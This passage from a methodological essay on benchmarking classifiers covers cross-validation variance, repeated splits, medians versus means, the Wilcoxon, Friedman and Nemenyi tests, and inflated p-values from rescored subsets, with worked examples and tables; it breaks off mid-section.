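The obstacle remains when working with the errors on individual cases instead of whole splits. *Estimating the standard error of cross-Validation-Based estimators of classifier performance* (2019) explains that the variance of K-fold cross-validation then depends on three quantities: the variance of the error on one case, the covariance between the errors on two cases in the same fold, and the covariance for two cases in different folds. Bengio and Grandvalet showed in 2004 that no estimate of this variance from a single K-fold run is unbiased for every distribution of the data.

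Fuchs, Hornung and colleagues (2013), in *A U-statistic estimator for the variance of resampling-based error estimators*, prove that the average over all possible splits with training sets of size g has an unbiased variance estimate if the dataset has at least 2g + 2 cases. That is enough to form two groups with no cases in common, each with a training set and a test case. The scores from the two groups are independent, so their product has the expected value μ², which is the term needed to estimate the variance. With 50 cases, the training sets could hold at most 24. Ordinary K-fold cross-validation always trains on at least half of the data, so it never meets the condition.

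The error from ignoring c can be large. Varoquaux (2017) reported in *Cross-validation failure* that with about 100 brain scans, cross-validated accuracy had a 5 per cent chance of being at least 10 percentage points too high and the same chance of being at least that much too low. In simulations, error bars calculated from the spread across folds were at most about 70 per cent of the correct width.

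### How much extra splits help

More splits can still make a retraining benchmark considerably more precise. Eve and colleagues measure the benefit as a "sample gain", which is how many times larger a single split's test set would have to be to match the precision of K splits.

Measuring the gain requires far more data than a small benchmark has. In each run of the main simulation, the researchers drew a new dataset, trained on 1,000 cases per split and tested on 250. They used another 100,000 cases to measure each trained model's true performance almost exactly. The difference between a model's test score and this near-true value is its evaluation error. The researchers averaged the errors over K splits, measured how much the average varied over 1,000 runs, and compared this with the error of a single split on increasingly large test sets. They did the same with 50 runs for two real tasks,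 finding cancer in tissue images and predicting the star ratings of Yelp reviews.

| Algorithm and data | 5 splits | 10 splits | 20 splits | 200 splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression, simulated | 2.7 | 3.7 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| Extremely randomised trees, simulated | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Small neural network, simulated | 3.3 | 5.0 | 6.8 | 9.9 |
| Random features, simulated | 3.6 | 6.6 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
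| WideResNet, tissue images | 5.3 | 6.5 | 11.1 | not run |
| XLM-RoBERTa, Yelp reviews | 3.6 | 8.6 | 11.1 | not run |

The last two rows have the highest gains on real data, and their intervals are wide. For both values of 11.1, the 95 per cent interval runs from 7.9 to 16.7.

Ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large coefficients, levels off near 5 because models from different splits make almost the same errors on the same cases. Testing a case a second time therefore adds little, so the gains level off once the splits have covered the whole dataset, which is five times the size of one test set. The random-features method draws new random transformations of the inputs at every fit, so its models make different errors on the same case. Averaging over several models then removes noise that a single model would leave in.

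Retraining on one fixed split with new random seeds, a common practice with neural networks, helps much less than retraining on different splits. In a simulation with 100 training cases, 20 fits of the random-features method gave a gain of 2.3 on a fixed split and 9.3 on 20 different splits. For ridge regression, the gain was only 1.0 on a fixed split, because all 20 fits are identical, and 3.9 on different splits.

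The sample gain differs from the reduction in total variance given by the formula above, because Eve and colleagues subtract each model's own near-true performance before they compare anything. This removes the variation caused by some training sets producing better models than others. They note that the covariance left after the subtraction is typically between a tenth and a thousandth of that of the raw scores. A gain of 15 therefore means the average score is close to the average quality of the models trained in that run. Another dataset of the same size might still have produced better or worse models throughout.

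This also helps to reconcile the result with O'Connell and Speiser's theory, which suggests that a single K-fold run already removes most of the noise from splitting. Their exact formula for the variance includes the joint effects of several cases, but their proof that K-fold cross-validation minimises the variance covers only the part due to each case's separate effect. The theory also concerns the total variance, and holds an algorithm's internal randomness fixed or averages it out. Those omissions are likely to matter for neural networks on small datasets. When Eve and colleagues repeated five-fold cross-validation four times on the tissue images, the gain rose from 3.9 to 7.1 for one network and from 5.0 to 8.5 for another, but only from 6.3 to 6.6 for a third.

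Since each split requires another round of training, it helps to know early whether more are worthwhile. Eve and colleagues propose a statistic called the redundancy, which needs only the first three to five splits:

1. For each pair of splits, find the cases that both held out.
2. On those cases, compute the correlation between the errors of the two models.
3. Average over the pairs and multiply by the test share t.

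If the redundancy is ω, the gain after K splits is roughly K/(1 + (K − 1)ω). When all the models make the same errors, ω equals t. With ω = t = 0.2, the formula gives 4.2 after 20 splits and 4.9 after 200, close to the measured values for ridge regression. With ω = 0.05, it gives about 10 after 20 splits.

High redundancy is a good reason to stop adding splits, but low redundancy is only a weak reason to continue. In a test on 243 preregistered simulated configurations, none of the runs in the top third for redundancy after three splits came from a configuration with a gain of 8 or more at 20 splits. In the bottom third, only 34 per cent came from a configuration with a gain of 7 or more. The statistic requires an error for each case, so it works for accuracy but not for the AUC. It also becomes unreliable with fewer than about 20 training cases.

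### Rescoring adds nothing to the mean accuracy

None of these gains is available when the model is fixed. Let the test set have N cases, and let aᵢ be 1 if the model classifies case i correctly and 0 if it does not. The accuracy on the whole test set is

A = (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N) / N.

The analyst now cuts the test set into five equal folds and computes the accuracy five times, leaving out a different fold each time. Each subset has 4N/5 cases, so the average of the five accuracies is

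(1/5) × (right answers in all five subsets) / (4N/5) = (right answers in all five subsets) / 4N.

Each case is missing from one subset and present in the other four. The right answers in all five subsets therefore add up to 4 × (a₁ + a₂ + … + a_N). The fours cancel, and the average is exactly A.

For example, suppose a system classifies 33 of 50 children correctly, with 8, 7, 7, 6 and 5 correct answers in the five folds. The subsets then contain 25, 26, 26, 27 and 28 correct answers out of 40, for accuracies of 0.625, 0.65, 0.65, 0.675 and 0.70. Their average is 0.66, which is 33/50.

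The proof holds for any division into five equal folds, so repeating the split a hundred times gives the same mean accuracy every time. The same argument covers sensitivity and specificity when every fold has the same number of patients and the same number of controls, as the challenge's published values suggest. The mean AUC can differ slightly between splits, but over many random splits it converges to the AUC of the whole test set, which the analyst could have computed directly. Mean precision and F1-score can also change with the split because their denominators vary between folds, but every value is still computed from the same 50 answers.

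The width of the boxes does not measure uncertainty either, because organisers could make them narrower by leaving out fewer children, without learning anything more about the systems. If each subset contains a share f of the test cases, chosen at random, the variance between subsets is (1 − f)/f times the usual estimate of the sampling variance of A. In the challenge f was 0.8, so the standard deviation of the subset accuracies would be about half the standard error for 50 children. It would be a third of the standard error with ten folds and equal to it with two.

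For a fixed model, treating each prediction as the toss of a biased coin gives a more realistic margin of error. Varoquaux calculates that with 100 independent cases and a true accuracy of 75 per cent, the observed accuracy will usually fall within 7 percentage points of the true value. With 50 children and an accuracy of 68 per cent, the same calculation gives a margin of about 11 points either way.

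### How the median creates ties

The median of the subset accuracies is usually close to A, but it is coarser. Each subset has 40 children, so its accuracy moves in steps of 1/40 = 0.025 and can take only 41 values. The whole test set allows 51 possible totals, from 0 to 50 right answers. Some systems with different totals must therefore have the same median, unless the median falls halfway between two steps.

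With random folds, a system with 27 right answers out of 50 will usually have five of them in the omitted fold, and a system with 28 will usually have six. Both are then left with 22 right answers and get a median accuracy of 0.55. In Task I, S2 and S4 tied for second place at this value, though one may have had one more right answer than the other. Sensitivity and specificity are coarser still, with steps of 0.05.

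Some of the published rankings cannot come from the medians alone. In Task II, S1 and S3 both have a median accuracy of 0.45, but S3 is ranked third and S1 fourth. On the false discovery rate, S2 and S5 share first place although their medians are 0.48 and 0.47. Schirmer and colleagues give no rule for assigning or breaking ties, but they may have used the pairwise tests. Counting the correct answers over all 50 children might have separated S1 from S3, since totals of 22 and 23 both tend to give a median of 0.45.

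The usual reason for preferring the median is that a few extreme values barely affect it. Rescoring uses only one model, so a technical failure in one training run can't produce such values. The median therefore gives no useful protection here, and it adds rounding. Its exact value can also depend on the random division into folds, whereas the mean accuracy is the same for every set of folds.

### When the median and the mean disagree

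The choice between median and mean matters much more with retraining. If an algorithm scores 0.60 on 19 splits and 0.20 on one where training failed, the median is 0.60 and the mean is 0.58. The median is unaffected by the low score, which is appropriate if a crashed computer or corrupted file caused the failure, but hides a real weakness if the algorithm did. The median would still be 0.60 if training had failed in this way on nine of the 20 splits, although the mean would be 0.42.

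In their Yelp experiment, for example, Eve and colleagues further trained two language models, BERT and XLM-RoBERTa, to predict a review's rating from one to five stars. In each of 50 runs, they drew a new set of reviews and split it 20 times, using 3,000 reviews per split to train the model and choose its best version. They then scored every trained model on 600,000 other reviews, which made the noise from testing negligible.

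On those reviews, BERT's mean accuracy was 0.0056 higher than XLM-RoBERTa's. But when the researchers compared the two on a single split, XLM-RoBERTa scored higher in roughly 70 to 85 per cent of runs, even with extra test data. XLM-RoBERTa's training sometimes failed badly, and those failures pulled its mean below BERT's.

BERT came first in 56 per cent of runs when scores were averaged over 20 splits, against 24 per cent with a single split. A larger test set did not help. BERT then came first in at most 18 per cent of runs, because a larger test set only gives a more precise measurement of a model that in most cases had trained successfully. Even 56 per cent is not much better than a coin toss, and such a small difference would reach significance within a single run even less often.

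An example with invented numbers shows why 20 splits may be too few. One algorithm always scores 0.59, while the other scores 0.60 when training succeeds and 0.20 when it fails. Their means are equal if the second algorithm fails 2.5 per cent of the time. If it fails 5 per cent of the time, its mean falls to 0.58, below that of the first. But if failures are independent, 36 per cent of 20-split runs will contain no failures, and in those runs the unreliable algorithm scores higher on every split.

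Eve and colleagues did not publish a ranking by medians. Since XLM-RoBERTa won most single splits, the median of the paired differences would very probably favour it. Comparing each algorithm's own median can give a different result. Suppose algorithm A scores 0.52, 0.53 and 0.55 on three splits, and algorithm B scores 0.51, 0.59 and 0.54. A wins two of the three splits, but B has the higher median, 0.54 against 0.53. Winning more splits, having the higher median and having the higher mean are different criteria, and a benchmark should state which one it ranks by.

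### Which summary fits which user

The mean suits someone who will train an algorithm many times and cares about the total number of errors, such as the maker of Dietterich's junk-mail filter, which learns separately for each customer. If every customer receives the same number of messages, the mean error rate determines how many messages the filters misclassify in total, including the errors from a filter that fails completely for one customer in forty. In the Yelp experiment, BERT was the slightly better choice for someone in this position.

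The median suits someone who wants to know what a typical training run will deliver and can easily spot and repeat a failed one. A researcher who checks each model on validation data before using it might reasonably prefer XLM-RoBERTa. Benchmarking the whole routine, including the check and the second attempt, would be better still. Eve and colleagues treat tuning and selection as part of the algorithm for this reason, as long as both use only the training portion of each split.

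Someone who can train only once, and for whom a bad model would be harmful, needs a measure of the lower tail, such as the score that 95 per cent of runs exceed or the share of runs that score below a minimum set in advance. Estimating these measures takes many runs. To have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, an analyst needs 59 independent training runs if one in 20 fails, and 119 if one in 40 does. Splits of a single dataset are not fully independent, so more runs may be needed.

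The natural summary of each of the challenge's five finished models is its metric on all 50 children, with a margin of error that reflects the number of children. A user worried about bad outcomes would learn more from separate results for boys and girls, or for younger and older children, than from the lower end of a box plot of random subsets.

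## The pairwise Wilcoxon test

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test compares two systems on a shared set of units, usually datasets. It needs one score difference per unit, and its p-value depends on how often each system scored higher and how the differences rank by size. Urbano (2026) notes in *Stop Using the Wilcoxon Test* that Wilcoxon introduced the test in 1945 to save calculation before computers, not to handle awkward data.

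### The procedure on nine datasets

The accuracies below are invented. Each is a percentage, already averaged over the splits of its dataset.

| Dataset | System A | System B | Difference | Rank of its size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1 | 82.0 | +2.1 | 5 |
| 2 | 71.5 | 71.9 | −0.4 | 1 |
| 3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 0 | dropped |
| 4 | 66.8 | 62.2 | +4.6 | 7 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 76.7 | +1.3 | 4 |
| 6 | 93.2 | 92.3 | +0.9 | 3 |
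| 7 | 58.4 | 59.1 | −0.7 | 2 |
| 8 | 75.9 | 72.7 | +3.2 | 6 |
| 9 | 69.0 | 63.2 | +5.8 | 8 |

1. Subtract B's score from A's on each dataset.
2. Drop any difference of exactly zero, which leaves eight here.
3. Rank the eight differences by size, ignoring their signs, with 1 for the smallest. Equal sizes share the average of their ranks.
4. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and those of the negative ones. The sums are 33 and 3.
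5. Find how often chance would produce sums at least this uneven.

To calculate the p-value, suppose that each rank is as likely to be negative as positive. Eight ranks then have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sign patterns. The negative ranks add up to 3 or less in five of them: no negative ranks, only rank 1, 2 or 3 negative, or only ranks 1 and 2 negative. In another five patterns, which favour B, the positive ranks add up to 3 or less. The p-value is therefore 10/256, or 0.039.

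The sign test, which only counts wins, gives a p-value of 0.29 for the same six wins and two losses. The signed-rank test gives a lower p-value because A's two losses are the two smallest differences. If they had been the two largest, the rank sums would have been 21 and 15 and the p-value 0.74.

With n non-zero differences, the p-value can never fall below 2/2ⁿ. Five datasets therefore cannot produce a significant result at the 0.05 level, even if A wins on all of them. For more than about 25 datasets, analysts use a normal approximation. If T is the smaller of the two sums,

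z = (T − n(n + 1)/4) / √(n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24),

and a value below −1.96 is significant at 0.05.

### What the null hypothesis says about the differences

The null hypothesis is that the differences are independent draws from a single distribution that is symmetric about zero. Symmetry means that an advantage of any given size, such as 3 points, is as likely for A as for B. Without symmetry, the 256 patterns of signs would not be equally likely.

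Many papers describe the test more loosely, as a comparison of medians. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) recommends it for "differences in median accuracies". *FairLENS* (2024), a study of speech recognition, gives the correct null hypothesis but treats a rejection as proof that the medians differ.

The test does not use the median of either system. As the three-split example in the previous section showed, one system can win most of the paired comparisons while the other has the higher median. The median of the paired differences is the right quantity only if their distribution is symmetric. *The robusTest package* (Ammous, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2022) shows that the test responds to whether pairs of differences average above zero. The positive rank sum equals the number of pairs that do, counting each difference as a pair with itself. The example with eight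 differences has 36 such pairs. The three made up entirely of A's two losses have negative averages, and the other 33 have positive averages.

Suppose A loses by 1 point on half of all datasets and wins by 3 points on the other half. The two systems win equally often, so zero is a median of the differences. But two randomly chosen differences have a positive average three times out of four, and with enough datasets the signed-rank test will almost certainly reject the null hypothesis. Ammous and colleagues add that without symmetry the usual p-values are not accurate even for a hypothesis about these pairs. Their software includes a corrected version for large samples.

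### The other Wilcoxon test

The Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which is equivalent to the Mann-Whitney test, is a different test meant for two unrelated samples. It compares every score in one sample with every score in the other and ignores which scores are paired. In the table above, A's accuracy is higher than B's in 43 of the 81 combinations and lower in 37, with one tie. The rank-sum test gives a p-value of about 0.8, compared with 0.039 from the signed-rank test. Accuracy ranges from 58 to 93 per cent across the datasets, which hides a difference of a few points between the systems unless the analyst compares them dataset by dataset.

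If a paper reports only "a Wilcoxon test", readers can't tell whether it was the signed-rank test or the rank-sum test. In some software, a single setting for paired data switches between them.

### Why Demšar recommended it

Demšar recommended the signed-rank test for comparing two classifiers over many datasets, mainly in place of the paired t-test, which divides the average difference by its estimated standard error. He objected that the t-test treats a gain of 2 points on an easy problem as equal to a gain of 2 points on a hard one. With fewer than about 30 datasets, it also requires roughly normal differences, but such samples are too small to check for normality. Finally, a few extreme results can distort the average and inflate its standard error. The signed-rank test ranks the differences by size and uses the ranks instead of the sizes themselves, so a larger gain still counts for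 more, but an extreme one cannot dominate.

In Demšar's example, two versions of the decision-tree algorithm C4.5 ran on 14 datasets. One used a fixed setting for the minimum number of cases in a leaf, and the other tuned it. The tuned version had the higher AUC on ten datasets and the lower on two, with two ties. Demšar prefers to split the ranks of the ties equally between the two sides rather than drop them, which gives rank sums of 93 and 12. With 14 datasets, a smaller sum of 21 or less is significant at the 0.05 level. Dropping the ties gives 71.5 and 6.5, which is also significant.

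The dataset is the independent unit, so each one contributes a single averaged difference to the test. Recent papers do this. *Do You Even Need More Data?* (2026) evaluates language models on tabular data and averages up to five runs per dataset before testing. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) compares training methods and averages first over the splits, then over four model families.

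Demšar also argued against counting only the datasets on which the difference is significant by itself, although this looks more cautious. Suppose A beats B on all 1,000 datasets, but never significantly. Chance could explain any one of those wins but is very unlikely to explain all 1,000, yet the count of significant wins would be zero.

### Mean ranks for more than two systems

With more than two systems, Demšar advised starting with the Friedman test, a single test of whether there are any differences at all. The analyst ranks all k systems on each of N datasets and computes each system's mean rank R. If the systems were equivalent, every mean rank would be close to (k + 1)/2. The statistic measures how far they spread around that value:

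χ² = (12N / (k(k + 1))) × (sum of the squared mean ranks − k(k + 1)²/4).

If the Friedman test rejects, a follow-up test is needed to find out which systems differ. The Nemenyi test declares two systems different when their mean ranks are at least one "critical difference" apart:

critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where q comes from a table and grows with the number of systems. Demšar introduced a diagram for the results, in which the systems stand along a line in order of mean rank and a bar connects those that do not differ significantly.

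Demšar's example compares four versions of C4.5 on the same 14 datasets. Their mean ranks are 1.96, 2.00, 2.89 and 3.14, and the Friedman statistic of 9.28 is significant. The critical difference is 2.569 × √(20/84) = 1.25, but the mean ranks of the best and worst versions differ by only 1.18. The analyst can therefore conclude that some of the four versions differ, but not which ones.

The signed-rank test ranks the sizes of the differences between two systems across datasets. Authors sometimes confuse it with follow-up tests on mean ranks, because both involve ranks. *Random Feature Pruning for Multi-Class Classification* (2026), for example, describes the signed-rank test as ranking the methods on each dataset and averaging those ranks, which is the Friedman procedure.

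### How a third system can change the verdict on two others

A system's mean rank depends on the other systems in the comparison. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016) show in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?* that the result of a mean-rank test between systems A and B can therefore change when other systems are added or removed, even if the scores of A and B stay the same.

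They demonstrate this with seven classifiers on 54 datasets, each scored by ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation. The comparison of interest is between naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and hidden naive Bayes, a more elaborate relative. Both pools below contain four classifiers, so the critical difference is the same.

| Other two classifiers in the pool | Gap in mean rank | z (2.64 needed) | Verdict |
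|---|---|---|---|
| J48 decision tree and AODE | 0.76 | 3.06 | different |
| J48 decision tree and J48 graft | 0.61 | 2.46 | not different |

The difference was significant in seven of the ten possible pools with two other classifiers, nine of the ten with three others, and three of the five with four others.

Benavoli and colleagues show the mechanism with an artificial example. On ten datasets A scores 50 and B scores 80, and on ten more the scores are reversed, so no test on the pair alone can find a difference. They then add three systems. Where B wins, all three rank between B and A, which puts A four places behind. Where A wins, none of them ranks in between, so B is only one place behind. The mean ranks become 2.5 for B and 4 for A, and the gap of 1.5 exceeds the critical difference of 1.4. A researcher could produce this effect unintentionally by entering a new algorithm along with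 several weaker variants. When the new algorithm beats an older one, the variants may rank between the two and widen the gap.

The mean-rank test can also miss a real difference because of the other systems in the pool. In a simulation with 20 datasets, B was better than A by one and a half standard deviations on average, and three other systems were far better than both. A sign test on A and B detected the difference 94 per cent of the time, while the mean-rank test detected it less than 5 per cent of the time. The mean-rank formula assumes that all orderings of the five systems are equally likely, which the analyst has already rejected with the Friedman test. Under that assumption, the rank difference between A and B has five times the variance it would have in a two-system comparison.

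As a remedy, Benavoli and colleagues propose testing each pair separately, using only the scores of those two systems, and correcting for the number of pairs. They prefer the signed-rank test where symmetry is plausible, and the sign test otherwise. For the two versions of naive Bayes, the signed-rank p-value is 0.0002 whatever other systems are in the pool.

### Does the overall test still serve a purpose?

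Defenders of the overall test worry about fishing, which means running many pairwise tests and reporting the ones that happen to be significant. Seven systems form 21 pairs to test. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) puts the chance of at least one false positive at 0.994 for 100 independent tests at the 0.05 level. *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020) warns of the same risk when researchers compare a new algorithm with each of its rivals in turn. *Ecological Cycle Optimizer* (2025) gives this risk as one reason for choosing the Friedman test over many rank-sum tests, and adds that pairwise results of "equal" may leave the ranking undetermined.

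This is a good argument against uncorrected pairwise tests, but Benavoli and colleagues propose corrected ones. A valid correction already limits the family-wise error rate, so requiring a significant Friedman test first can only remove findings. The Friedman test alone also gives little protection, because one very poor system is enough to make it reject, and it then does nothing to prevent false positives among the rest. It is still a reasonable summary of whether a benchmark separates its entrants at all. Dau and colleagues, whose archive holds 128 time-series datasets, keep it as a first step and follow it with corrected signed-rank tests instead of the Nemenyi test.

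### The Multiple Comparison Matrix

That combined procedure still orders the systems by mean rank, so adding or removing one system can change the order of two others. The usual corrections also make the cut-off for one pair depend on the other pairs. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) therefore proposes the Multiple Comparison Matrix, a grid in which the order of two systems and the numbers comparing them don't depend on any other system. The grid sorts the systems by average score, and each cell gives the average difference between two systems, the number of wins, ties and losses, and the uncorrected signed-rank p-value.

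These are the entries for four time-series classifiers on 108 datasets, in order of average accuracy, with the differences in percentage points:

| Pair | Average difference | Wins / ties / losses | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiROCKET and ROCKET | 1.19 | 63 / 10 / 35 | 0.0023 |
| MultiROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 1.27 | 60 / 12 / 36 | 0.0149 |
| MultiROCKET and InceptionTime | 1.60 | 65 / 9 / 34 | 0.0008 |
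| ROCKET and H-InceptionTime | 0.08 | 51 / 8 / 49 | 0.7452 |
| ROCKET and InceptionTime | 0.41 | 58 / 7 / 43 | 0.1549 |
| H-InceptionTime and InceptionTime | 0.33 | 51 / 21 / 36 | 0.0489 |

Sorting the grid by average accuracy is open to Demšar's objection that a point of accuracy may not mean the same thing on different datasets. Because the p-values are uncorrected, readers who scan a large grid for small values may also find some that arose by chance. Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues accept this because they treat the p-value as a description of how strongly two sets of results diverge, not as a prediction for new datasets. Researchers usually develop their algorithms on the same public benchmarks they later report results on, so it is hard to regard the datasets as a fresh random sample.

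### Verdicts that do not chain

The last three rows of the table seem to contradict each other. At the 0.05 level, ROCKET does not differ significantly from H-InceptionTime or InceptionTime, but H-InceptionTime beats InceptionTime. This can still happen after correcting for multiple tests. In the corrected analysis by Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues, which also includes a fifth classifier, H-InceptionTime does not differ significantly from MultiROCKET or ROCKET, but MultiROCKET beats ROCKET.

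"Not significant" means there is not enough evidence of a difference, not that the classifiers are equal, so the results don't contradict each other. Two classifiers can each show no significant difference from a third and still differ significantly from each other. The p-value depends on how consistent the differences are as well as how large. ROCKET has a larger average lead over InceptionTime than H-InceptionTime does, but its lead is less consistent, so its p-value is higher.

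A set of pairwise results may therefore not yield a ranking. In Demšar's example, a version of C4.5 did not differ significantly from either a better or a worse group. It would be nonsense to say that it belongs to both; the correct conclusion is that the data are insufficient to tell which group it belongs to. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) still produces an order by scoring each method by the number of others that significantly outperform it. By that rule, H-InceptionTime would share first place with MultiROCKET, since no method significantly outperforms it, and ROCKET would rank below both despite having a slightly higher average accuracy than H-InceptionTime.

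### Ties, asymmetry and tiny differences

The signed-rank test has other weaknesses that remain even when the datasets are independent.

Most software drops zero differences by default, so a report should give the number of ties. Suppose systems A and B from the first example had tied on 92 datasets instead of one. Dropping the zeros would leave the same eight differences and the same p-value of 0.039, although the systems performed identically on 92 per cent of the benchmark. Pratt's method, which ranks the zeros with the other differences before discarding them, gives 0.078. Demšar's method, which splits the zeros' ranks equally between the two systems, gives about 0.49. Demšar warns against rounding scores to one or two decimals before the test, because this creates ties and makes real differences harder to detect.

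**Asymmetry.** Suppose A wins by 1 point on 80 datasets and loses by 4 points on 20. The average difference is zero, but the rank sums are 3,240 and 1,810, which gives a p-value of about 0.009 in A's favour. Urbano measured how often such false positives would occur in information retrieval, where researchers compare search systems over a set of queries. Urbano first computed the skewness of 53,703 sets of differences between real systems. Skewness measures asymmetry and is zero for a symmetric distribution. Urbano then simulated differences with similar skewness and a true mean of zero, drawing 100,000 samples for each setting. The table gives the false positive rate of each test at the 0.05 level.

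| Skewness | Signed-rank, n = 50 | Signed-rank, n = 500 | t-test, n = 50 | t-test, n = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (about the median of the real data) | 0.061 | 0.156 | 0.052 | 0.051 |
| 1 (75th percentile) | 0.092 | 0.452 | 0.054 | 0.051 |
| 1.5 (90th percentile) | 0.141 | 0.757 | 0.058 | 0.051 |

More data makes the signed-rank test worse, but it makes the t-test more accurate because averages of large samples are close to normal. Urbano concludes that information retrieval researchers should stop using the signed-rank test.

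These are false positives only if the null hypothesis is that the two averages are equal. If two systems are interchangeable, their differences are symmetric, and the signed-rank test's false positive rate stays at 5 per cent. Urbano suggests that this may explain why some earlier simulations favoured it. The choice of test therefore depends on what the benchmark ranks by. For a benchmark that ranks by average score and has well over 30 datasets, Urbano's case for the t-test is strong, provided that a point means the same on every dataset. With 15 datasets of very different difficulty, Demšar's reasons for using the signed-rank test still hold. A plot of the differences helps in either case. A formal test of symmetry helps less because, as *Time for a change* points out, failing to reject symmetry does not prove it.

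The p-value does not indicate whether a difference is large enough to matter. If classifier A is more accurate than classifier B by 0.0001 on each of 20 datasets, the p-value is 2/2²⁰, or about 0.000002. With more datasets, smaller and less consistent advantages also become significant.

### Effect sizes, and two recent examples

A report should therefore give the size of the difference in the units of the metric. The Hodges-Lehmann estimate, which is the median of all the pairwise averages described above, best matches the signed-rank test. For the eight non-zero differences in the first example, it is 2.1 points, with a 96 per cent confidence interval from 0.1 to 4.5. The interval assumes symmetry, as the test does. The plain median of the differences is easier to explain, and the mean is the better choice when the ranking uses means.

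Wins, ties and losses should accompany this figure. The matched-pairs rank-biserial correlation is the difference between the test's two rank sums divided by their total, so it lies between −1 and 1. In the example it is (33 − 3)/36 = 0.83. It measures the consistency of the differences more than their size, and would equal 1 for the twenty wins of 0.0001. Cliff's delta is another common choice. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* sensibly treats a negligible delta as no difference, whatever the p-value. But in its usual form Cliff's delta ignores the pairing, as the rank-sum test does, and for the first example it is only 0.07.

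*TabOmics* (2026), which presents a model for biological data, follows most of this advice. It averages each metric over the folds of a task, runs corrected signed-rank tests on the task averages, and reports wins, losses and the median difference beside each p-value. It also warns that a non-significant difference does not show that two models are equivalent. Because its tasks are not fully independent, it treats the p-values as summaries of consistency across tasks.

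In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared interpretable models on 137 regression and 79 classification datasets, scoring each model on each dataset by its median over four folds. They ranked the models with the Friedman and Nemenyi tests, and also ran corrected signed-rank tests on every pair. Almost every pair of regression methods differed significantly. One exception was ordinary linear regression and LASSO, a variant that can drop unhelpful inputs, and they conclude that LASSO simplifies the model without compromising predictive performance. A non-significant test cannot support that conclusion, though a confidence interval for the difference could if it excluded every loss large enough to matter.

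## Why tests on repeated splits find differences that are not there

A significance test run on the scores from 500 splits treats them as 500 independent observations, even if they all come from the same 50 patients. More splits then tend to lower the p-value without adding any patients. Repeated splitting can make an average score more precise, as the section on medians explained, but it cannot provide the independent cases that the test assumes.

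### Fifty patients scored 500 times

Suppose two finished models, A and B, classify the same 50 patients. A is right and B is wrong for 7 patients, while B is right and A is wrong for 5. For the other 38, both are right or both are wrong, so A has two more correct answers than B.

McNemar's test uses only the 12 patients on whom one model is right and the other wrong. Twelve fair coin tosses split 7 to 5 or more unevenly with probability 3,172/4,096, so the exact p-value is 0.77, and a lead of two patients could easily arise by chance.

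Now suppose the analyst rescores the same answers on 500 subsets of 40 patients, as the connectomics challenge did. Each patient is in four of every five subsets, so A's mean lead is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 patients. The lead varies, with a standard deviation of 1.4, because each subset leaves out different patients. A is ahead on about 79 per cent of the subsets, level on 15 per cent and behind on 6 per cent.

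If the analyst treats the 500 leads as independent, the signed-rank test gives a z of about 17 and a p-value below 10⁻⁶⁰. Because z grows with the square root of the number of subsets, it would be about 5 with 50 subsets and about 53 with 5,000. Using enough subsets would therefore push the p-value below any fixed cut-off.

McNemar's test assesses whether A would do better than B on new patients from the same population. The signed-rank test on subsets assesses whether A tends to lead when someone draws 40 of these particular 50 patients, which we already know because A has the higher total. Even a lead of one patient would be "significant". If A alone were right on 6 patients and B alone on 5, a paired t-test on 500 subsets would give a t of about 13, although the exact McNemar p-value would be 1.

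The test on subsets uses a standard error of 1.4/√500, or 0.06 patients. But when each subset contains 80 per cent of the cases, the spread between subsets is only about half the sampling error, as shown in the section on medians. The correct standard error is therefore about 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 patients, 45 times the value the test uses. Dividing the lead of 1.6 by 2.8 gives 0.57, which is far from significant. The 500 subsets carry as much information as 50/40 = 1.25 independent test sets of 40 patients.

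### What 50 children can show about the challenge

S5's median accuracy of 0.68 in Task I probably corresponds to 34 correct answers out of 50, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.54 to 0.79. (The 11-point margin given earlier is for 90 per cent confidence.) S5 therefore probably does better than guessing, but its accuracy on new children could be anywhere from slightly above one half to nearly four fifths.

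Comparing S5 with the runner-up, S2, requires each system's answer for each child, because both systems classified the same children. The published tables contain only summaries, but the totals limit what those answers could have been. Suppose S5 classified 34 children correctly and S2 classified 28, which fits S2's median of 0.55.

| Only S5 right | Only S2 right | Exact McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|
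| 6 children | 0 children | 0.03 |
| 7 children | 1 child | 0.07 |
| 15 children | 9 children | 0.31 |

The last row is roughly what we would expect if the two systems' errors were unrelated. With these totals, S5's lead would be significant at the 0.05 level only if S2 had also misclassified every child that S5 got wrong. Even then, the p-value would be far above the challenge's cut-off of 0.0001.

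A test on 500 subset scores passes that cut-off very easily. Schirmer and colleagues report a "pairwise Wilcoxon test" without specifying whether it is the signed-rank or the rank-sum version, but the problem affects both. If two systems' totals differ by one child, either test would typically give a z above 8, and a z of 3.9 is enough for a p-value of 0.0001. The challenge's significance marks are therefore almost no help in judging whether the order would hold for other children.

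### When every split trains a new model

Retraining on each split adds real variation, but the splits still share most of their data. Suppose an analyst has J differences between two algorithms, one per split. Let s² be the variance of a single difference and ρ the correlation between the differences on two splits, treated here as the same for every pair of splits. By the formula in the section on medians, the average difference has a variance of

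s² × (1/J + ((J − 1)/J) × ρ).

The analyst knows only the sample variance of the J differences, S², which is on average s² × (1 − ρ). In terms of S², the variance of the average becomes

S² × (1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)).

The ordinary paired t-test uses S²/J and leaves out the second term, which does not shrink as J grows. The next table shows the consequences for normally distributed differences with ρ = 0.1, a value often assumed for ten-fold cross-validation.

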